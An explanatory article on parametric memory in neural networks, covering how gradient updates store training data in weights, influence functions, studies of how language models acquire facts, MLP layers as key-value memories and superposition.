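# Parametric memory: how neural networks store what they were trained on and express it later

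## What parametric memory is and what would show that it exists

Parametric memory is information about the training data that a neural network holds in its weights, and that can affect the network's output without being in the current input. When a language model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", the prompt does not name the city and the model has no reference text to look it up in. The answer comes from the weights, which training adjusted partly in response to sentences about Dante. After training, the weights are the network's only record of the training text.

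### The network and its training

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers the calculation produces, and they change with each input.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

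p(next token | tokens so far) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector (a list of numbers) that the network computes from the text so far. The matrix W and the vector b are weights that turn h into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To train the model, a program compares the probabilities with the token that came next in the training text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely.

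Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which both add their output to the stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately by multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In the Dante sentence, the prediction happens at the word "in", so attention heads have to bring information about "Dante" to that position, because an MLP layer can only use information already in that position's vector.

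Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. All of these stages change the same weights, so any of them can store memories.

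Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many fine-tuning experiments use a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes an original weight matrix W0 and learns a small correction to it:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. LoRA also suits the study of memory because whatever the fine-tuning stored is in B and A, so a researcher can remove it, scale it or add it to another copy of the model.

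### Weights, context and database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) systematically tested whether weights could serve as a store of facts. The researchers took facts from sources such as Wikidata, turned each into a sentence with a gap, and measured how highly a model ranked the right word. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. The strongest model they tried was BERT-large, which has 340 million weights and fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. On open-domain questions, the right word was among its first ten guesses 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for a database that a purpose-built system had extracted from text. BERT-large is tiny by today's standards, which makes it more striking that ordinary pretraining left so many usable facts in it.

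The name comes from work on retrieval the following year, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Lewis, Perez and colleagues called the weights of their text generator its "parametric memory" and paired it with a "non-parametric memory", an index of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. A second network finds the chunks that best match a question, and the program joins them to the question and gives the combined text to the generator.

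That joining step matters because a retrieved passage can affect the model only by becoming part of its input. Information can therefore be stored in an external database, in the current input and the activations computed from it (contextual memory), or in the weights (parametric memory). *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, draws the same division but calls contextual memory "working memory". Lewis and colleagues could update their system's answers by swapping the index, with no further training. Contextual memory is lost when the input is removed. Changing what is stored in the weights requires training the model or editing them directly.

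A single answer can also combine the sources. On a standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8 per cent of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Some of that must come from parametric memory, but perhaps not all, since a passage can contain clues without stating the answer.

A cleaner comparison gives a model the same information in its context and, separately, in its weights. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, using four small models of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Their fifty examples used invented words, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. They either left the examples in the context or trained the weights on them for 2 or 20 steps and then removed them. When asked for a fact stated in the examples,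 every model scored 100 per cent from context, but none scored above 5 per cent from the weights alone. Training one model for 200 steps did not help much (4.67 per cent). On a task that required comparing two numbers and then adding or subtracting them by a learned rule, however, one model trained for two steps scored 41 per cent from weights, compared with 26 per cent from context and 64 per cent with both. Brief training on fifty examples is very different from pretraining, so these results are not evidence that weights are bad at holding facts. They do suggest that the same information can help with different tasks depending on whether it is in the context or the weights.

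*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "parametric memory" more broadly, to include activations and key-value caches (saved activations from earlier tokens), because these lie inside the model. That definition includes both what disappears when a conversation ends and what remains, so it is unhelpful for studying what training leaves behind.

### Passages, facts and dispositions

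Neural networks can store passages word for word in their weights. Lewis and colleagues found a very small example when their system was writing a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway. Once it had produced the first token of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it stopped depending on any particular retrieved document. They suspected that the generator had stored the rest of the title, so they gave it the words "The Sun" without retrieval, and it completed the title. Researchers test for longer passages in the same way, by supplying the opening and checking whether the model continues with the exact wording.

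A fact, such as Dante's birth in Florence, is less tied to wording. Someone who knows it can both answer "Where was Dante born?" and complete "The birthplace of Dante is". A model may do one and fail at the other. Petroni and colleagues found that for some relations, changing the sentence template changed the results for the same facts, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains.

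Training can also give a model dispositions, which are tendencies such as a tone or a preference. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of customer-service replies that open with an apology. The model may then apologise when answering questions about geometry, even though the data contained none. No single sentence is the correct output, and one apology proves little, so the evidence is a change in how often the model apologises over many outputs, compared with the same model before fine-tuning. This habit can be called memory because it is a lasting effect of particular training content, just as "Florence" is, and psychologists already use the word to cover skills and priming.

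### Four tests for a memory trace

A right answer on its own is weak evidence that training stored anything specific. A model that answers "London" when asked for the birthplace of anyone with an English-sounding name will often be right without having stored anything about the person. Petroni and colleagues therefore included a baseline that ranks answers only by how common they are for the relation. Researchers want to find a trace, which is a lasting change in the weights that particular training content caused and that affects later behaviour.

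Neuroscientists have been looking for the same thing in brains for over a century. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, trace the search back to Richard Semon, who in 1904 introduced the word "engram" for the physical change an experience leaves. Karl Lashley later spent more than thirty years looking for one. He taught rats a maze, cut out pieces of their cortex, and found that memory loss depended on how much tissue he removed, not on its location.

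Two mouse experiments revived the field. In the first, Josselyn's group caused a small random set of neurons in the amygdala to become part of the memory of a tone paired with a shock, and then killed those neurons. The mice stopped freezing at the tone but could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons did not stop the freezing. In the second, Tonegawa's group tagged hippocampal neurons that were active while mice received shocks in one box, and made those neurons sensitive to light. The mice froze when the researchers switched on the light in a different box, where the mice had never been shocked.

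These experiments are persuasive because they intervene on the cells. In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) insist that being active during a memory is not enough to make a group of cells an engram. Inhibiting the cells should also impair the memory, and reactivating them should bring it back.

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) group the requirements under four names, apply each to neural networks, and turn them into a formula for estimating a trace from trained weights. Their running example is a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, including cats.

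Specificity means that the candidate trace has an effect only where its own content is involved. The cat component should do nothing when the picture shows any of the other nine classes. In a language model, a trace for Dante's birthplace should affect answers about where Dante was born but not answers about where Petrarch was born.

Reactivation means that a suitable cue brings back the internal state associated with the memory. In mice, cells active during learning fire again at recall more often than expected by chance. In the network, the component should reproduce the activations the trained network shows for cats. This is a stricter test than getting the label right, since different activations might produce the same label.

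To test sufficiency, the researcher adds the candidate trace to a network that lacks the memory and checks whether the ability appears. This corresponds to the light in the second box. The test is awkward for a language model because a network that cannot yet process English cannot use a fact about Dante. A sensible recipient would be a copy of the same model saved shortly before it learned the fact, if one exists.

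If the trace is necessary, subtracting it should stop the network from recognising cats but still let it recognise the other nine classes. It has to keep recognising the others because damaging an early layer would also stop it from recognising cats, but only by stopping it from recognising anything. The mouse experiment controlled for this by killing an equal number of other cells, and a network experiment can likewise subtract an unrelated change of equal size. If cat recognition survives the subtraction, the result is ambiguous, because a second copy of the memory elsewhere in the weights could be sustaining it.

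The list could be drawn up differently. Josselyn and Tonegawa sort the evidence into observation, loss of function, gain of function and mimicry, which means implanting a memory of something that never happened. The review *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* credits Semon with four properties: persistence, reactivation by a cue, content and dormancy. Any version should include persistence, because a change that the next hour of training erases is hardly a memory.

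Researchers can train a network twice from the same starting point, once with the content and once without it, and compare the two, which they can't do with a mouse. For large models this control costs too much to run often, so most studies rely on substitutes.

### How far the comparison with human memory goes

The comparison is most useful for separating storage from retrieval. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe mice that received a drug blocking protein synthesis straight after fear training. A day later, the mice barely froze in the box where they had been shocked. Shining light on the tagged neurons still made the mice freeze, even eight days after training, so the engram existed but the natural cue could not retrieve it. A language model may likewise fail a question whose answer is stored in its weights, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the weights lack the fact.

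It is less clear which kind of human memory parametric memory should be compared with. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan asked a researcher on the AI Engram project whether the engram in a network is like the memory of an event, like general knowledge, or like a skill. The researcher, who recounts the exchange in *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, eventually replied that the search is for the structural change that learning makes in a system, whatever function that change serves. That is a reasonable research programme, but it leaves Dayan's question open.

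Parametric memory bears especially little resemblance to human memory for events. A person can often recall where and when they learned something, but standard training does not record the date or source of each update, and the model has no file of past updates to search. It may give the year a novel was published, because many texts state it, but it cannot look up when it was trained on the novel. Han and colleagues borrow terms from cognitive science throughout their survey, but they warn against treating these terms as evidence that human and parametric memory are equivalent.

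Brains also keep changing after they have stored something. Feitosa Tomé, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, simulated a network of spiking neurons and found that some neurons dropped out of an engram and others joined it over the following 24 hours, while recall became more selective. Their experiments on mice supported the model's predictions. An ordinary language model's weights don't change during or between conversations. The exception is test-time training, which Niu and colleagues used to write their fifty examples into the weights before asking the question. If a chatbot brings up a user's name a week later, it is usually because a program saved a note and put it back into the prompt, which makes it contextual memory.

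## How a training example changes the weights

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. For one common component, the linear layer, we can write down exactly what each example adds to the weights. A linear layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. An MLP layer contains two linear layers, and a language model uses another to turn its final vector into vocabulary scores.

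### The update of one linear layer

Take a layer that receives a vector x and outputs y = Wx. During training, a program runs an example through the network and computes the loss L, a number that is higher the worse the prediction was. It then works backwards from the loss to find how much L would change if each entry of y were slightly larger. Those rates of change form a vector, ∂L/∂y. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying the j-th entry of x and adding the result to the i-th entry of y. Its own rate of change is therefore the i-th entry of ∂L/∂y times the j-th entry of x. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

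new W = old W + e xᵀ, where e = −η ∂L/∂y

The constant η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and e is the error signal. The term e xᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of e times the j-th entry of x.

Suppose a language model is trained on text that continues "Dante was born in" with "Florence", and the model gave "Florence" a probability of 0.2. With the usual loss, the error signal at the last layer is η(1 − 0.2) = 0.8η for "Florence" and slightly negative for every other token. The update adds 0.8η times the layer's current input vector to the row of weights for "Florence", so similar vectors will then produce a higher score for "Florence".

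Adding up all the updates, and applying the trained layer to a new input x, gives

Wx = W0x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x)

Here W0 is the starting matrix, and xₜ · x is the dot product of the two inputs, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular. The trained layer's output is its untrained output plus every past error signal, each weighted by how similar its input was to the new one. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer and trace the mathematics to work from 1964. The dual form has the structure of a key-value memory, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. If a new input is perpendicular to every training input, the output is W0x, the same as before training.

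### Interference between similar inputs

Suppose W0 is zero and there are two training examples, with inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new input, (0.8, 0.6), has a dot product of 0.8 with the first and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the second. The output is 0.8e₁ + 0.96e₂, so both examples affect it even though the new input matches neither.

The training inputs also overlap (x₁ · x₂ = 0.6), so after both updates the output for x₁ is e₁ + 0.6e₂. Training on the second example has changed the output for the first, which is called interference.

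To see the size of the effect, suppose the output is a single number, the target is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and each error signal is the target minus the current output. The first update has e₁ = 1. It raises the output for x₂ to 0.6, even though the layer hasn't trained on x₂ yet, so e₂ = −0.6. The second update lowers the output for x₂ to its target of 0, but it also lowers the output for x₁ from 1 to 0.64. If x₂ had come first, it would have produced no error, because the weights would still have been zero, and the final outputs would have been 1 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. The error signal for an example therefore depends on what the layer learned before it.

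A second pass through the two examples in the original order raises the output for x₁ to 0.87 and leaves the output for x₂ at 0. Further passes bring the output for x₁ closer to 1. Repetition works here only because the inputs point in different directions. If they were identical, no weights could produce both targets.

Irie and colleagues looked for these effects in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded every input to every layer during 3,000 updates of 128 images each, which gave 384,000 stored inputs per layer. For each test image, they added up the similarity weights for each class of training image. In the last layer, the class with the highest total matched the network's answer for 84.7 per cent of the test images it classified correctly and 60.1 per cent of those it got wrong. These totals ignore the error signals, so they were unlikely to match the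 network's answer every time.

They then trained a network on the digits first and on pictures of clothes afterwards, using the same ten output labels for both. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent. In one case the network labelled a clear "1" as a "3", and the training images with the highest total similarity in its last layer were dresses, which also had label 3. Every digit update was still in the sum, but the clothing updates interfered with them. In this sense, plain gradient descent never deletes anything, even when the network can no longer do what it learned.

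### What the sum does not show

A deep network passes the output of one layer, often after a non-linear step, to the next. The dual form holds for each linear layer separately, but not for the network as a whole. A layer's inputs also change during training. The vector that "Dante" produces in the twentieth layer depends on the nineteen layers below, so the vector stored early in training may be a poor match for the one "Dante" produces at the end.

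Most language models are also trained with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so the contributions of earlier updates fade. Momentum spreads each example's effect over the steps that follow. The Adam family of optimisers, which is standard for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the change is no longer an exact outer product.

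Even for one layer under plain gradient descent, deleting an example's term from the sum is different from training without the example. In the numerical case above, deleting e₁ leaves an output of 0.96 × (−0.6) = −0.576 for the new input. Training on the second example alone would have left the output at 0, because e₂ only corrected the first example's effect.

Recording the updates can still be informative, though it takes a lot of storage. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* stored the weight changes due to each example in a language model with 12.2 million weights, which took 882 gigabytes. Examples containing the word "war" had repeatedly caused unusually large changes to one neuron in the third layer. Switching that neuron off changed the prediction in 56 per cent of the 232 sampled cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after it was switched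 off. The neuron's activations alone did not distinguish it from other neurons. The method failed almost completely for a neuron in the first layer. Switching it off changed predictions of 330 different tokens, but the training records had linked only eight of them to the neuron.

### Influence functions

For larger models, researchers estimate the effect of leaving an example out. Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and an output of interest z′, the estimate is

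I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training example z changes with each weight, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output z′. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data largely fixes the weights and one example can move them only slightly, so H⁻¹ reduces what those directions add to the score. A high positive score means that the model would have been worse at predicting z′ without z.

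The link with the dual form is clearest without H. For a single linear layer, the score is then the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the dot product of the two vectors ∂L/∂y. An example scores highly if its input was similar to that of z′ and it pushed the layer's output in a direction that also lowers the loss on z′.

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian, H, with 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice it is approximated. Some methods leave H out, and others estimate the curvature from much smaller matrices, one or two per layer. The gradients are also large. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each example's gradient is as large as the model itself.

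*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with the theory that more computing power would not solve. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. The effect of removing one example also depends on the randomness of training, so it can differ between two retraining runs. Finally, removing examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a model learned Dante's birthplace from a thousand pages, removing any one of them may change nothing.

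Results on large models have been mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential for only 30 to 55 per cent of the questions. In another large study, TrackStar's developers found that ordinary keyword search was better than influence functions at finding texts that state a given fact. The comparison is a little unfair to influence functions, since a text can affect an answer without stating it. Still, the result means that a high influence score is weak evidence that the model learned the fact from that text.

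A fairer test needs a case where the source of the knowledge is known. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a grammatical construction or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences containing it and another without them. They checked that only the first model had learned the item, then tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but many did not contain the construction or fact itself, and the proportion varied with the method and the item. Retraining is still the way to confirm an attribution, and it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining alone.

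### How a fact accumulates over many exposures

Researchers can avoid the attribution problem by inventing facts, because they then know exactly when a model is trained on them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers had published its training data and intermediate copies, and inserted passages about made-up subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either repeated word for word or reworded each time. After every step, the team used 1,800 fill-in-the-gap sentences to measure the probability the model gave the right words.

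Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps, and then it fell until the next exposure. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several statements. The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-weight one, but a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

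Between exposures, the model lost some of what it had gained, quickly at first and then more slowly. The share of the gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so as much disappeared between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a linear fall against the logarithm is logarithmic decay. Identical repetition produced bigger gains than rewording, but those gains faded faster (for exact wording in the middle copy, the slope was 0.25 for repetition and 0.21 for rewording), and after 2,000 steps the two had reached similar levels. One would expect fading if later examples interfere with earlier ones, but the experiment did not identify which examples caused it.

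Chang and colleagues infer from these curves that a model can learn a fact only if the interval between its appearances in training stays below some limit. If the fact comes up again before the last gain has faded, the gains accumulate. If it comes up less often, the model starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts. This would explain why models are poor at obscure facts. Chang and colleagues extrapolated the limit from the fitted lines, and they expect it to differ between facts.

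The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on the set-up. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes pretraining models with 360 million weights on data in which invented facts appeared different numbers of times. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

More passes over the same text can also reduce a model's recall of facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on a set of documents for 100 passes with LoRA. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is still learning facts.

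### The plateau before recall

OLMo could already recall facts when Chang and colleagues began their study. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines how that ability first develops. The researchers trained a transformer with 44 million weights from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute could be expressed with many sentence templates. They tested the model on templates it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a sentence from training.

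The model soon learned how common each answer was, for instance which cities often appear as birthplaces. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level an ideal model would reach if it knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

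The outer-product update helps explain the delay. An error in predicting James's birthplace can change what the network stores about James only if it reaches the layers that process his name. It reaches them through the attention heads that copy information from the name to the position of the prediction. Before those heads work, the error mostly changes how the network responds to "was born in", a phrase that is the same for everyone.

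Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving copies of one model at different points in training and supplying their attention patterns to a second model, which learned everything else from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps worked worse than untrained ones, apparently because attention early in training shifts from the name to the words that show the type of attribute. This is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck, at least in small models trained on uniform data.

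Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because the model could develop the attention patterns on the frequent people and then use them for the rest. But it also slowed learning about the rare people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave the best results. In every case, as soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it began to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in it.

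The plateau finding is about recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recall from recognition, which means judging whether a given answer is correct. It reports that the two appear at different points in training, in the same order across model families, so a single curve for "knowing" a fact would not show the difference.

### Why varied phrasing matters

A model can predict its training text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and asked the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy, but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly.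 With five biographies per person, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6 per cent correctly. Even a model with 682 million weights still failed on the questions after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

The explanation is what the model linked each attribute to. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could name the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer appeared, when it became almost perfect. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions, the classifier was almost perfect as soon as the person's name had appeared.

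The update had tied the error signal for the employer to an input that mixed the name with the birth date, the university and everything else that always came first. A question supplies only the name, so it matches that input poorly. Birth dates fit this account, because they came straight after the name in every biography and the model answered 33 per cent of questions about them correctly. Order seems to matter more than wording. Five shuffled versions of the same six sentences raised average accuracy to 70 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for five reworded versions in a fixed order.

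Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 120,000 invented people and newer models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, got the first token of an attribute right about 96 per cent of the time on its training text, whether it had seen one biography per person or five. On new wordings it scored 13.8 per cent after one biography and 95.1 per cent after five. To explain the difference, they analysed a simplified one-layer transformer and derived that a token receives less attention when it appears with more varied answers. With more biographies per person, each stock phrase appears with a wider range of answers, so attention moves from the phrase to the name. The derivation needs strong assumptions, including simplified attention, but its prediction about attention held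 in the one-layer models they trained.

### New text leaking into unrelated answers

If a layer responds to similar inputs in similar ways, learning one sentence should affect others. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They generated 1,320 short texts, from plain facts to scrambled words, each containing one of twelve keywords. They inserted a single text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, tested the model, and started again with the next text. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model generated the statement that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion, and it also used the word for sand and human skin.

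Priming is the increase in the keyword's probability on unrelated prompts with the same theme, measured as the probability after training divided by the probability before and averaged over the prompts. The probability the model gave the keyword in the text before training on it predicted priming well. If that probability was below about one in a thousand, priming usually followed, and if it was above, there was very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures, with 20 batches between them, were enough to produce it. Prompts on other themes, such as jobs after a text about a colour, showed much less priming. When models were given the text in their context instead of being trained on it, the keyword's probability predicted priming much less well.

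The error signal is only slightly larger for a very surprising word than for a less surprising one. On the correct token's score it is η(1 − p), which is 0.9η when p is 0.1 and 0.999η when p is 0.001, and that difference is too small to produce a threshold in priming. A surprising word does need more total change before the model predicts it confidently, so priming might grow with how much the model has memorised. The two rose together over the first five updates in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

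Two methods did reduce priming. Rewriting a text so that intermediate phrases lead up to the surprising keyword cut priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in the other two models. The rewriting raised the keyword's probability but kept the meaning, so this result also supports the view that low probability causes priming. The second method, discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes, cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 per cent, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia as well as before. The changes that spread a new association to other contexts are therefore at least partly separable from the changes that store it.

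## The forms in which associations are stored

The outer-product update links inputs with outputs in a single matrix. Many researchers interpret an MLP layer's two matrices as a lookup table, where the first matrix detects an input and the second produces the response. In this associative account, a model stores each fact as a link between otherwise arbitrary vectors. More recent experiments suggest that networks can also store facts in the positions of the vectors.

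### MLP layers as key-value memories

Leaving out its constant terms, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

The input x is a row of d numbers taken from the residual stream at one token position. K and V are weight matrices with m rows and d columns each, and f is a simple non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying x by Kᵀ takes the dot product of x with every row of K, so the layer's output is also

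MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of K detects inputs that point in a similar direction. The layer applies f to the dot product of kᵢ and x, multiplies the corresponding row vᵢ of V by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. Each key and its value make up one of the layer's m units.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, build a layer like this by hand, with one unit for each word in the vocabulary. The unit's key is the word's embedding, the vector the network uses to represent that word. Its value adjusts the score of every possible next word by the logarithm of the probability that the next word follows the unit's word. In a trained model, nobody has chosen the patterns, so researchers have to look for them.

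Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what individual feed-forward units respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer. They picked ten units from each layer, ran the training text through the model, and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each unit most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 units, and 3.6 on average. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television programmes. Patterns of wording dominated the first nine layers, and patterns of meaning were more common in the layers above.

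To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each row of V by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token. They then compared the top-scoring token with the one that came next in the unit's strongest training example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11, they matched for up to 3.5 per cent of units, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. This is strong evidence that some units link a pattern to its continuation, but most units failed the test even in these later layers. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may represent information differently from the output layer, in which case the test would not show what their values do.

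Units also rarely work alone. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its units' top predictions. So although an MLP layer has the arithmetic of a key-value table, it probably doesn't store a fact such as Dante's birthplace in a single row.

### Are single units the right pieces?

If one unit responds to three or four patterns, the layer's activity might be easier to interpret when divided up another way. A popular method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares these features with the original units. The newer models tested in the paper multiply each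 coefficient by a second number computed from x, but the output is still a weighted sum of the rows of V.

In one test, a language model summarised what activates a unit or feature and then used the summary to predict where else it would be active. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the original units scored 0.71 and the autoencoder's features 0.78. Keeping only the ten most active units at each position raised the units' score to 0.77. But a network with random weights scored 0.68, so the test is weak evidence of what training stored.

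One of the researchers also rated 50 units and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and could make sense of 14 of the units and 15 of the autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues found a pattern in every unit, but their standard was much lower. They counted a pattern shared by three examples out of 25, while this rating required a clear pattern across a feature's top ten examples.

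Ye and colleagues also used a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the output of a whole MLP layer from its input. They compared the value vectors of the layer's 9,216 units with those of the transcoder's 16,384 features, counting a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more as a rough match. They found no match for 41 per cent of the units and 66 per cent of the features. The transcoder may have split the units into simpler parts, or it may have produced features that the original layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which, and their result is a good reason to be careful about claiming that a model stores something in a particular feature.

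### Superposition

If a layer has more patterns to represent than it has units, some units must respond to several patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition as when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is hard to avoid in a model like Llama 3 8B. As *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out, its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the model has to score more than 128,000 tokens.

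A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that their number grows exponentially with d. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between two of them is about √(1/d), which is 1/64 when d is 4,096.

Suppose a matrix stores N associations as a sum of outer products, W = Σ vᵢuᵢᵀ, where all the vectors have length 1 and random directions. Presenting the first key gives

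Wu₁ = v₁ + Σ (uᵢ · u₁) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 pairs. The output contains the right answer at full strength plus a little of every other answer. To retrieve the answer, we take the dot product of the output with each candidate and choose the highest. The right candidate scores about 1. For a wrong candidate, each unwanted term usually contributes an overlap between two keys times an overlap between two values, or about 1/d. Since these contributions have random signs, N of them add up to about √N/d.

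With d = 4,096 and N = 100,000, the noise in a typical wrong candidate's score is about 0.08. The highest score among the 100,000 wrong candidates should be only about 0.4, so the right answer still scores higher, even though the matrix holds 24 times as many associations as it has dimensions.

The noise becomes a problem as N approaches d². Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) show in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a single matrix can store about d² associations, and an MLP layer about md, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that one step of gradient descent can produce the single-matrix version. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a sharper limit for large matrices, N log N = d²/2, or about 630,000 associations when d is 4,096. Real models use their matrices for more than storing isolated pairs, so these figures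 are not estimates of how many facts a model contains.

Noise is also worse when many features are active together, because each one interferes with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that networks can tolerate superposition because most features are rarely active, and because a non-linear step can remove small unwanted values. But that step also shrinks the values the network needs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* describes how an attacker can exploit this interference by crafting inputs that activate combinations of features natural text never produces.

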